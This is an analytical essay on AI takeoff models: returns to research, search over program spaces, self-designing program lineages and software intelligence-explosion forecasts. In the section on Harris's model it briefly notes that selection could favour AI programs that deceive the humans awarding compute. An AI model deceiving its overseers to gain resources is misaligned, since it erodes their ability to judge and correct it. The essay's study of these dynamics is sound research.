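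Jones shows that a thin tail can produce the same growth if the number of draws rises fast enough. He treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion. If each recipe's productivity is drawn from an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore to N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity in the long run. If the draws came from a lognormal distribution instead, the growth rate would rise exponentially.

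The heavy-tailed model allows constant growth from a steady flow of large improvements, whereas the thin-tailed model requires a growing number of small ones. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the constant number that Kortum's model predicts. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Jones interprets this increase as evidence for thin tails. Changes in patent law make the comparison uncertain, though a measure of breakthrough patents also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

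The combinatorial model also changes the condition for a runaway. In an exponential space with a mean of 2, a searcher with an intelligence of 10 gets 100 draws under the squaring rule. The best of them is typically 9.2, so the searcher stalls. If it could instead evaluate every combination of 10 ingredients, it would get 1,024 draws and typically reach 13.9. With one ingredient per point of intelligence, it would keep growing by about 39% a round. Whether a tail is heavy enough for a runaway therefore depends on the rule that links intelligence to the number of draws.

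Testing 2^I programs soon becomes physically impossible. At an intelligence of 100, it would take about 10³⁰ tests. Jones recognizes the problem and suggests that researchers quickly discard bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. That is plausible, but it means the searcher is no longer sampling at random.

### From the tail index to returns on research

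Growth economists usually measure progress with an equation for a single level of technology, A. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write its growth rate as

θ × A^(−β) × (research effort)^λ,

where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much parallel effort helps. If λ is 1, the solution makes A^β rise in proportion to cumulative research, so A eventually grows as cumulative research to the power 1/β. The best of K Pareto draws grows as K^(1/a). If every unit of research buys one draw, the two formulas describe the same curve, with β equal to a.

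Returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles, taking λ as 1. Steady returns of r therefore correspond to a Pareto tail with an index of 1/r. If draws per round rise as I^b, the runaway condition a < b becomes

r × b > 1.

If research effort is proportional to intelligence (b = 1), returns must exceed 1. The squaring rule in the 2020 simulation has b = 2, so returns above 0.5 are enough.

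Erdil and colleagues estimated returns in several fields, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimated them for the efficiency of AI systems. The last column converts the central estimates into tail indices, assuming that doubling research effort doubles the number of draws.

| Field | Returns r | Uncertainty | Matching index 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25–0.32 | two estimates | 3.1–4.0 |
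| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 1.2 |
| AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.93 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.63 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.28 |

All the central estimates for software are above 0.5, so each would give a runaway under the squaring rule. Under the proportional rule, the estimate for Stockfish is below the threshold for a runaway, and the estimate for AI efficiency is almost exactly at it. Tadepalli's simulations also require AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of them.

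The data behind these estimates are weak. For Stockfish, simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. In four of the software fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds that estimates for three areas of AI fall on both sides of 1, and that the measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

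The implied indices are also hard to take literally, because five of the seven rows have an index of 1 or less, which gives a Pareto distribution an infinite mean. The measured returns may still be right, but the low indices suggest that something besides random draws from a fixed space contributed to progress, such as more computing power for experiments or ideas from neighbouring fields. The sizes of individual past gains are separate evidence about the tail.

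Returns can also change as technology improves. Around a quality of 10, the lognormal space with s = 2 thins out like a Pareto space with an index of 0.8. The matching index is 1.9 at a quality of 1,000 and 3.5 at a million. Returns therefore fall from about 1.2 to less than 0.3, so someone who measured them early might wrongly predict an endless runaway.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. One of its examples is low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so it can improve by at most a factor of two. The paper estimates the strength of the present feedback loop without assuming a value distribution. In its calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham, Althoff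 and colleagues roughly estimate the current effect at 9% and think it has been increasing.

### Real search is neither independent nor blind

The main objection to the calculation is that nobody improves algorithms by drawing programs at random. Successive attempts resemble one another, and researchers choose where to look. These two differences have opposite effects, and either can reverse the result.

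Similar attempts are worth less than independent ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. Science as a whole may have a milder version of this problem. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.63%.

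If I² similar tests are worth only I independent ones, the best algorithm that a searcher at 10 finds in the Pareto space with a = 1.5 is typically about 4.6. Since this is below 10, the run that exploded with independent tests now stalls in the first round. Jones notes that results for independent draws can still hold when the correlation between draws falls off quickly, because each block of similar draws then acts like one independent draw. An agent that keeps proposing the same few changes does not meet that condition.

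Scarce computing power can also stop the number of tests from rising with intelligence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if computing power and research labour are poor substitutes, effective research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. Suppose computing power limits the searcher to 100 tests a round. Even with a = 1.5, its best program after a thousand rounds would typically have a quality of about 2,150, which the unrestricted searcher passes in five rounds.

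Directed search has the opposite effect. *Innovation as a search process* notes that researchers learn from progress and stop considering techniques far below the current standard. Suppose the searcher can ignore every program less than half as good as its own and draw from a Pareto distribution that starts at that threshold. With a = 3, the index at which progress stalled before, the searcher's quality now typically goes from 10 to 23, then 94, then about 980. Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable for a similar reason, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would match an exceptional AI researcher. In terms of search, the better researcher draws from a better distribution rather than drawing more often.

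The threshold of 2 therefore applies to a searcher that draws independently from a fixed Pareto space and whose number of tests is the square of its intelligence, not to AI in general. A thin tail across all programs also doesn't rule out a takeoff. The formula for the best of K draws still applies if F̄ describes the programs that a particular searcher tries and K counts its effectively independent attempts. F̄ and K can both change as the searcher improves, so a model has to specify how.

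## Other takeoff models and the spaces they assume

The random-draw calculation assumes that no improvement depends on another and that every improvement is equally open to every searcher. Models published in 2025 and 2026 either relax some of these assumptions or replace the space of algorithms with a growth equation, and several of their conclusions come from that choice.

### Discovery on an NK landscape

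The NK model generates landscapes of adjustable ruggedness. Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger introduced it in the late 1980s to describe how genes interact. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) defines a candidate as a string of N traits, each with two possible states. Each trait makes a random contribution to the candidate's fitness, and that contribution depends on the trait's own state and the states of K other traits.

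Suppose a program has two traits, a file format and a file reader, and each can be old or new. The old pair scores 0.65, the new pair 0.85, and either mixture 0.25, because the parts don't fit together. Here N is 2 and K is 1, and the old pair is a local peak because changing either part alone makes the program worse. If K were 0, each trait would contribute independently, so a searcher improving one at a time would always reach the single peak. At the other extreme, when K is N − 1, changing one trait redraws every contribution, so neighbours have unrelated fitness. A candidate beats all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1), so a landscape with 100 traits has about 10²⁸ local peaks.

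Chen and Tang prove that when K grows in proportion to N, exponentially many candidates are almost as good as the best one, and any two of them differ in about half of their traits. A searcher close to the maximum must change nearly half of the traits in a single step to get from one of these candidates to another without losing fitness.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses this landscape to simulate discovery. Each of 100 traits stands for a hypothesis, and confirming the hypothesis flips the trait. Luuk adds dud hypotheses, which never change fitness, and prerequisites, which the searcher must confirm before testing certain other hypotheses. At each step, the searcher picks one hypothesis and spends resources to test it. It keeps the change if fitness rises and otherwise never tests that hypothesis again.

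Intelligence in this model is the probability, called q here, that the searcher picks the available hypothesis with the largest gain. Otherwise it picks at random. Luuk sets q at 0.1 for a regular searcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The times below are how long the searcher takes to make its last improvement, averaged over 100 runs. K is 2 in the first two scenarios, 4 in the digital ones and 6 in the physical ones. In the scenarios with gates, ten hypotheses on which many others depend take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case.

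| Scenario | Known at start | Duds per trait | Cost of a test | Time, q = 0.1 | Time, q = 0.9 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with gates | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
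| Physical, with gates | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The multiplier in the last column is the regular searcher's time divided by the superintelligent searcher's. Luuk also derives a formula for it. If a share g of the available hypotheses would raise fitness, one pick succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)g, so the multiplier is

(q_high + (1 − q_high)g) / (q_low + (1 − q_low)g).

With q_high at 0.9 and q_low at 0.1, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.7 when half of the hypotheses are good and 8.3 when one in a hundred is. As good hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches q_high/q_low, which is 9. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels caps the speed-up no matter how difficult the task is.

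### Where the ceiling of nine comes from

The ceiling follows almost entirely from the definition of intelligence. In the digital scenario, a perfect searcher (q = 1) takes 9.4 time units. Dividing that by q values of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 10.4 and 94, close to the simulated times of 10.5 and 90.3. In the physical scenario, the perfect searcher takes 902 units, and the same division gives 1,002 and 9,020, compared with simulated times of 979 and 8,753. The interactions between traits therefore have little effect on the multiplier. If Luuk had set the regular searcher's q at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would have been 90.

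The definition also caps intelligence, because q cannot exceed 1. Under the formula, a perfect searcher can beat one with q = 0.9 by at most 11%, and the simulated gains ranged from 2% to 12%. Luuk takes this as a sign that more cognitive sophistication could add little.

The answer changes if intelligence is defined as the ability to recognise duds without testing them. Say one searcher discards 90% of the duds, another discards 99.9%, and both pick at random from what is left. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, the first searcher succeeds in 9% of its tests and the second in 91%, about ten times as often. If one in a million is good, the second succeeds about 100 times as often as the first, and a third searcher that discards 99.99% of the duds is almost ten times faster again. Under this definition, harder problems leave more room for intelligence above the level that Luuk calls superintelligent.

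For very weak searchers, the size of the pool matters more than the ceiling. Luuk also tries a nearly random searcher with q = 0.0009, for which the ceiling is 1,000, but the largest multiplier is 82. The digital scenario starts with 90 unconfirmed traits and 900 duds, and the searcher never repeats a test, so it can't need more than 990 tests. That alone keeps the multiplier below about 94, though this limit would be higher with more duds.

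Luuk's other main conclusion is that a large multiplier need not mean rapid progress. Adding three duds per trait raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 7.5 because the regular searcher slows down, while the superintelligent searcher's time rises only from 12.2 to 13.1. This point doesn't depend on the landscape, and it applies to any forecast that reports only a ratio of speeds.

The absolute times depend heavily on the assumed duration of a test. The perfect searcher takes about 95 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one, mostly because Luuk makes each test take 100 times as long. Searchers also run one test at a time. Luuk calls the fixed test duration the model's strongest structural commitment and concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

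As a takeoff model, the simulation's largest gap is its lack of feedback. Luuk argues that the prerequisites represent recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since confirming one hypothesis can open up many others. But q and the resources needed for a test stay the same throughout a run, so discoveries don't improve the searcher's ability to make more. All the searchers confirm about 9 to 12 hypotheses and end at roughly the same fitness. The simulation measures how quickly a searcher of fixed ability works through a short list, so it can't show a takeoff or rule one out.

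### A tree of self-designing programs

niplav had wanted to replace the grid with an infinite binary tree. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an infinite tree of another kind, in which each branch leads from a program to a successor that it might design. A program and its successor can have almost nothing in common, and no program ever appears twice.

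Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors, and humans cannot change these probabilities. Humans do control how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. A program's abundance in the next generation is the sum, over its possible parents, of

parent's abundance × parent's fitness × probability that the parent designs it.

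By Fisher's fundamental theorem, average fitness in the biological version of this model never falls without mutation, and it rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. With mutation, average fitness can fall even on a smooth landscape, because the offspring of a population on a narrow peak keep landing off it. Selection can then favor a lower but wider peak, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". In Harris's formula for two dimensions, if one peak is twice as high and the other is ten times as wide, selection favors the wider one when mutations are as large as the width of the higher one.

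On the tree, average fitness can fall forever. For example, each program might be able to design only one successor, with half its own fitness. The model allows this because it doesn't require programs to design better successors. A capable AI might even have reason to build a worse one, because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success. Suppose program A and all its descendants have fitness 2, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 3. If A and B start out equally common, A's line is twice as large after one generation, but B's is larger from the third generation on. Harris therefore ranks programs by their lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which their descendants multiply, which is 2 for A and 3 for B.

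Harris first tries a mild condition, that every program has a fixed minimum chance, say 10%, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This stops fitness from collapsing, since its long-run geometric average is at least 10% of the highest reachable fitness, but the average in each generation can still rise and fall forever.

The locking condition is stronger. Every program must have at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only designs further copies of itself. Suppose a program with fitness 2 puts 10% of its offspring into a locked copy and 90% into a line whose fitness stays at 1. In the first generation, the locked copies make up 10% of the population. They double each generation while the other line stays the same size, so they make up 64% by the fifth generation and 99% by the eleventh. Without the locked copy, the whole population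 would have a fitness of 1.

Harris proves that with locking and an upper bound on fitness, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. Without a bound this can fail, because each new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring have zero fitness. If programs lock only 10% of their offspring, close to 90% of the population can have zero fitness at some times.

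Locking is easier to satisfy than it sounds, since keeping the old model and being able to go back to it achieves something similar. The searchers in the 2020 simulation and in the random-draw calculation do this automatically, because they switch only to a better program. Harris's result shows how much those models depend on that rule. The rule requires that somebody can tell which program is better, and in Harris's model, fitness is only the computing power that humans decide to award. If deceiving them also raises fitness, selection favours deception along with ability.

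The convergence theorem implies little about takeoff speed. It holds whether the best program is ten generations away or ten billion, and the highest reachable value depends on design probabilities that the model does not specify. Trees on which progress is explosive, steady or absent are all consistent with the theorem.

### Apples at different heights

In Harris's tree, a program's own design ability determines what it can reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* makes this idea simple enough to calculate with. Possible improvements are apples at heights from 0 to 1. A human can reach all of them, while an AI agent can reach only those below a height λ. If apples are spread evenly, the share remaining is

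λ × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hx),

where x is spending on human work, y is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples that nobody has picked. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach half of the apples and finds them five times as fast as a human does for the same money (λ = 0.5, h = 1, a = 5). Spending 0.2 on the agent leaves 68% of the apples, while spending 0.2 on humans leaves 82%. But when the spending is 1, the agent leaves more apples than humans do (50% versus 37%).

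The plan with the lowest total spending starts with the agent and switches to humans once the agent's returns have fallen to the human level. In this example, that happens after spending about 0.28, when 62.5% of the apples remain. Humans alone would have to spend 0.47 to get that far. A second agent run of the same size would replace only 0.16 of human spending, and a third about 0.05. Any number of agent runs can replace at most 0.69 in total.

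The model therefore predicts a one-time jump from each new agent. Once the agent has picked the apples it can reach, human work removes the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of spending as before, so progress returns to its old rate from a more advanced point. A later agent with a longer reach produces another jump. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* still predicts that overall progress will look smooth, because developers release new models often, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and AI also assists human researchers directly.

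To model self-improvement, the paper lets the apples increase the robot's height. Each generation of agents picks everything within its reach, and the next generation's reach is a constant β times the number of apples picked so far, after subtracting a minimum number. Progress by agents alone sustains itself if

f(λ) × β > 1,

where f(λ) is the density of apples at the agent's present reach. The product plays the same role as Yudkowsky's multiplication factor k, but here it can change with height. A dense cluster of apples can start an acceleration, and a gap above the cluster can end it.

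The condition changes if humans have already picked some of the apples. Suppose they have taken 40% of the apples at every height they can reach. An agent whose reach grows within that range finds only 60% of the original density, so a product of 1.2 falls to 0.72 and progress fizzles. The original condition applies again above human reach, where nobody has picked anything. In this model, past human effort makes self-sustaining progress harder below human level but not above it.

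These conclusions depend on a fixed stock of apples that don't affect one another. In Luuk's simulation, confirming one hypothesis can make others available. If picking a high apple made new low ones grow, agents would have more to do after each human discovery, and their contribution would no longer come in separate jumps. The apple paper acknowledges that human discoveries may have this effect but leaves it out of the equations, and it describes the self-improvement version of the model as a proof of concept.

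### One technology level and one returns parameter

Most economic models of takeoff do not represent individual improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress would accelerate if AI systems did all AI research with a fixed amount of hardware.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. If that pattern continued, efficiency would mathematically become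 infinite after eight months.

Progress accelerates only if returns to research, r, exceed 1. In the first example r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7. Forethought's best guess for present AI software is between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because researchers had ever more computing power for experiments when they made past discoveries. Progress would accelerate at some values in this lower range but not at others.

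Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns the equation into a forecast. It starts from AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. The returns r fall by a fixed amount with every doubling and reach zero at an assumed limit to what software can achieve. The simulation draws its four inputs from these ranges:

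| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden reach their median for r by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because training efficiency also makes AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

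The forecast gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. Surprisingly little of this depends on the feedback. In the model, software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, it would have to be at least 6 to produce three years of overall progress, and at least 20 to produce ten. Under the assumed range, the chances of this are 60% and 17%. The simulation, which includes the feedback, gives 57% and 18%.

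Averaged over all the runs, acceleration and slowdown therefore roughly cancel out over a year, but they matter more over shorter periods. With a constant speed-up, the probability of three years of progress in four months would be 21%, and the probability of ten years of progress in four months would be zero. In the simulation, these probabilities are 41% and 12%. So the assumed returns and limit strongly affect the most extreme outcomes, while the headline one-year result mostly reflects the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden based the initial speed-up on surveys, other forecasts and a simple economic model, whose estimates mostly fell between 5 and 28.

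### The case for compressing the space

A single technology level has a practical advantage, because researchers can estimate its growth without listing the improvements behind it. They need a record of efficiency, such as the computing power required to reach a fixed score, and a record of research effort. No such records exist for Luuk's K, Harris's design probabilities or the density of apples just above an agent's reach.

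Compression can also be exact, as in Kortum's model, where researchers draw independently from a fixed distribution. The chance that the next draw beats the best technology so far then depends only on how good that technology is, not on how researchers reached it. Something similar may hold approximately when progress consists of many small gains from many sources, as Hanson expects, because individual surprises then average out.

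The equation also lets someone who rejects the 60% figure identify the input they dispute, change it, and run the model again. Forethought describes its forecast as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and asks readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers.

### The case against it

The current level does not show which improvements are left. In the apple example, spending either 0.47 on humans or 0.28 on the agent leaves 62.5% of the apples, so the two situations are identical in a one-number model. But half of the remaining apples are low after the human work, compared with a fifth after the agent's work. Spending a further 0.28 on the agent would therefore pick 23% of the original apples if humans had worked first, and 9% if the agent had.

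*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* makes the same argument about landscapes. Two searchers at the same elevation can have very different prospects, depending on what surrounds them. In Kortum's model, surroundings don't matter because each draw is independent.

This matters for forecasts because r is estimated mostly from periods when humans did the research, whereas the forecasts are about AI researchers. If AI systems have already made the easy improvements before they can automate all research, the measured returns will be too high. Davidson and Houlden recognise this problem and also simulate a gradual build-up to full automation. Their broad conclusion still holds, but the variant still describes software with one number, so it can't represent the difference between improvements that suit AI systems and those that don't.

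The assumed equation can also produce results that have nothing to do with the space of algorithms. In the usual form, where the rate of progress is a power of the current level A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if the rate is proportional to A × log A, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

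The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes matters even more. Suppose a system's rate of improvement equals the square of its level, starting from 1. Under continuous improvement, the level reaches infinity at time 1. If each improvement takes one unit of time to develop before it can help with the next, the level is only 2 at time 1, then 6, 42 and 1,806 at times 2, 3 and 4. This is still extremely fast, but it has no vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that stepwise growth can reach infinity only if the time steps shrink towards zero quickly enough.

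The same correction applies to the eight-month explosion in the paper-writing example. If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because developers have to train each new system, software improves 64-fold in eight months and then doubles every month. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could shorten training. Developers could, for example, use a 30-fold efficiency gain to train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. The need for training would then delay the acceleration but not prevent it, as long as training can keep getting shorter.

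A smooth equation also can't show whether self-improvement produces sudden jumps, which is the question behind niplav's simulation, because it rules them out from the start. Davidson and Houlden say that they don't model how AI would improve software, and that their model makes extreme outcomes in both directions look too unlikely because it leaves out paradigm shifts and an early end to progress.

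A possible compromise is to track two levels, one for improvements within reach of current AI systems and one for those beyond it. These levels are hard to measure because the apple-picking model defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so researchers can't sort the remaining improvements by height until agents have tried to find them.

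## Measurements of real program and architecture spaces

Nobody has mapped the space that a takeoff model needs, in which every candidate is an AI system and its quality is its skill at AI research. Researchers have measured simpler spaces by testing random programs, training every network in a restricted family, and recording the candidates tried during a search. Their results help test whether real spaces resemble niplav's artificial terrain, where nearly every cell has some value and neighbouring cells are almost equally good.

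### How rare a working program is

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wanted a computer to invent machine-learning algorithms with very little human guidance. Each candidate in their space is a program with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction from an example, and one learns from the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, which leaves out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

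AutoML-Zero estimates how rare good programs are by generating programs at random and counting those that beat a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, about one program in 10 million did, even though the search was made easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each part. According to the paper, good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in a trillion. At 10,000 programs a second, the highest speed it gives for one processor core, random sampling would take about 17 minutes to find a one-in-10-million program and three years to find a one-in-a-trillion program.

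niplav's largest grid has 43 million cells. If good programs were as rare there as in the linear regression test, the grid would contain about four of them. At one in a trillion it would almost certainly contain none. The actual terrain is far more generous.

Real and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies a good program from a population and changes the copy at random. On linear regression it was five times as efficient as random sampling. The gap widened on harder tasks, until random sampling found nothing while evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network, including backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks. In a larger experiment that began with empty programs and a much longer list of operations, 13 of 20 searches produced an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network. These searches used ten thousand processes running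 for five days. At 2,000 programs a second per process, the low end of the stated speeds, that would be almost nine trillion programs.

Real and colleagues attribute evolution's advantage to stepping stones, which are partial discoveries that are useful in themselves and lead to better ones. So a takeoff model in which most candidates are worthless is more realistic than one in which quality varies smoothly, but it also needs stepping stones, which it would lack if it just scattered a few good programs at random among trillions of bad ones.

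### A complete table of small networks

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) measured every design in a much narrower space. The designs are small modules for an image-recognition network, with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. Each network stacks copies of one module inside a fixed outer frame. After removing duplicates, they trained each of the remaining designs, about 423,000 in all, three times at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. This took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

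Most of the designs classify over 90% of the test images correctly, and the best reaches 94.32%. Moving from a fairly ordinary design at 90% to the best in the space cuts the mistakes per 100 images from 10 to 5.7, a drop of less than half. This resembles the bounded distribution in the random-draw calculation.

Neighbouring designs also perform similarly. Ying and colleagues count adding or removing a connection, or changing an operation, as one edit. On random walks through the space, accuracies stay correlated up to a distance of about six edits. A random sample has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the dozen top designs, but 35.4% of the space lies within six edits of one.

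The encoding has 21 possible connections and five nodes with three possible operations each, so about 807,000 encodings lie within six edits of any given one, although many are invalid or duplicates. To search that far, a brute-force searcher like niplav's would have to examine more encodings than there are distinct designs. A hill climber tests 31 neighbours per step, so it could cover the same distance with fewer than 200 tests if accuracy rose at every step. The correlations suggest that it often does, but they don't guarantee it.

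This is the real space that most resembles diamond-square terrain, because it has few bad candidates, gentle slopes and a low ceiling. Human choices gave it these features. Ying and colleagues set the size limits so that the space would still include modules like those of ResNet and Inception, two successful human designs, and they chose training settings that worked well on average for 50 random designs. Real and colleagues observe that researchers had built earlier architecture spaces to be dense with good solutions, and that simple random search often did almost as well there as advanced methods. Only one program in 10 million was good, while a majority of the network designs were good. This difference probably owes more to what people decided before the search began than to any difference between programs and networks.

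*NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a later table of this kind, covers fewer designs (15,625) but gives results on several datasets, so researchers can check whether a design that does well on one also does well on another.

### Random edits to working software

A random edit to a working program often leaves it working, even though a random program almost never works. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 22 programs, 14 of them production software. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code at random, and only in code that the programs' tests run. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test, and the rate was at least 21.2% for every original program.

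The obvious suspicion is that the tests were too weak to notice the damage. Schulte and colleagues therefore compared groups of programs with very different tests:

| Programs | Tests | Edited versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs | Run every statement | 26.7% |
| Benchmarks from testing research | Thousands per program, nearly full coverage | 29.8% |
| Production software | Run 38% of the code on average | 43.7% |

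Weak tests may explain part of the higher rate for production software, but they can hardly explain the 27% for sorting programs. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 of the surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Some printed different spacing, some repeated a calculation, and others changed a variable that no longer mattered.

Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the experiment on six Java projects. Of 180,207 edited versions, 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed all the tests. They report a rate of 23.9%, counting only the versions that compiled. Schulte and colleagues count all edits, which would make the Java rate 13%, lower than theirs but still far higher than the share of random programs that work. The number of tests covering a statement had almost no effect on the rate. The type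 of edit mattered more. About 52% of additions left the program passing all its tests, compared with 22% of deletions and 15% of replacements.

niplav's terrain has no equivalent of these harmless edits, because two neighbouring cells almost never have exactly the same value. Suppose a program has 1,000 one-edit variants, of which none is better and 300 are equally good. A hill climber that accepts only improvements is stuck. One that also accepts ties can move to any of the 300 and examine their variants, up to 300,000 more programs, and then repeat the process. A local peak in a toy model may therefore be a plateau with exits in real software.

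Some evidence suggests that such plateaus are large and useful. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion-sort program of 175 assembly instructions and accumulated 250 successive edits without failing a test. In another experiment, they planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug.

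Edits that don't change a program's behavior also waste computation. Real and colleagues made their search four times as fast by recognizing programs that behaved like earlier ones and reusing the earlier scores. If the check took almost no time, about three quarters of the programs must have behaved like earlier ones despite having different code.

The number of edits that count as harmless depends on how programs are scored. The tests in the software studies are pass or fail, but speed would also matter in a takeoff model. Of the 35 sorting variants that Schulte and colleagues inspected, 20 belong to categories of change that may affect running time. A finer score would turn some of the plateau into small slopes, both up and down.

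### A graph of algorithms written by language models

In the older studies, the computer made random changes. Researchers now often ask a language model to rewrite the program instead, which makes it unclear what counts as a neighbour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* by building a graph from the search itself. Each node is an algorithm the model wrote, and a link joins two algorithms if one was in the prompt that produced the other.

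The experiments used EoH, a framework that keeps a population of 20 algorithms and asks a language model for new ones based on them, up to 2,000 per run. The six tasks were packing items into bins as they arrive, three kinds of route planning, getting a simulated car over a hill, and finding a formula for bacterial growth. Of the six models, two came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-Mini) and two from DeepSeek (DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-V3). The other two were GLM-3-Turbo and Qwen2-Turbo.

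Liu and colleagues found rugged landscapes with many local peaks of similar quality, especially in packing and route planning. They found no funnel, an overall slope that clusters the best peaks together, so that moving from one peak to a better one tends to lead towards the best of all. Diamond-square terrain often has something like a funnel, because its first and largest random amounts raise or lower whole regions. Without a funnel, reaching a good peak gives little information about where a better one is, much as on a rugged NK landscape.

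The six tasks differed too much for a single smoothness setting to describe them all. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. In the bacterial growth task, 98% were far from the best, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even a tiny change to a formula can alter its fit a lot. In the car task, most algorithms did badly, a few did very well, and none fell in between. The task itself may explain that gap, since a car either gets over the hill or doesn't, but a searcher's score would still jump suddenly, however gradually its code changed.

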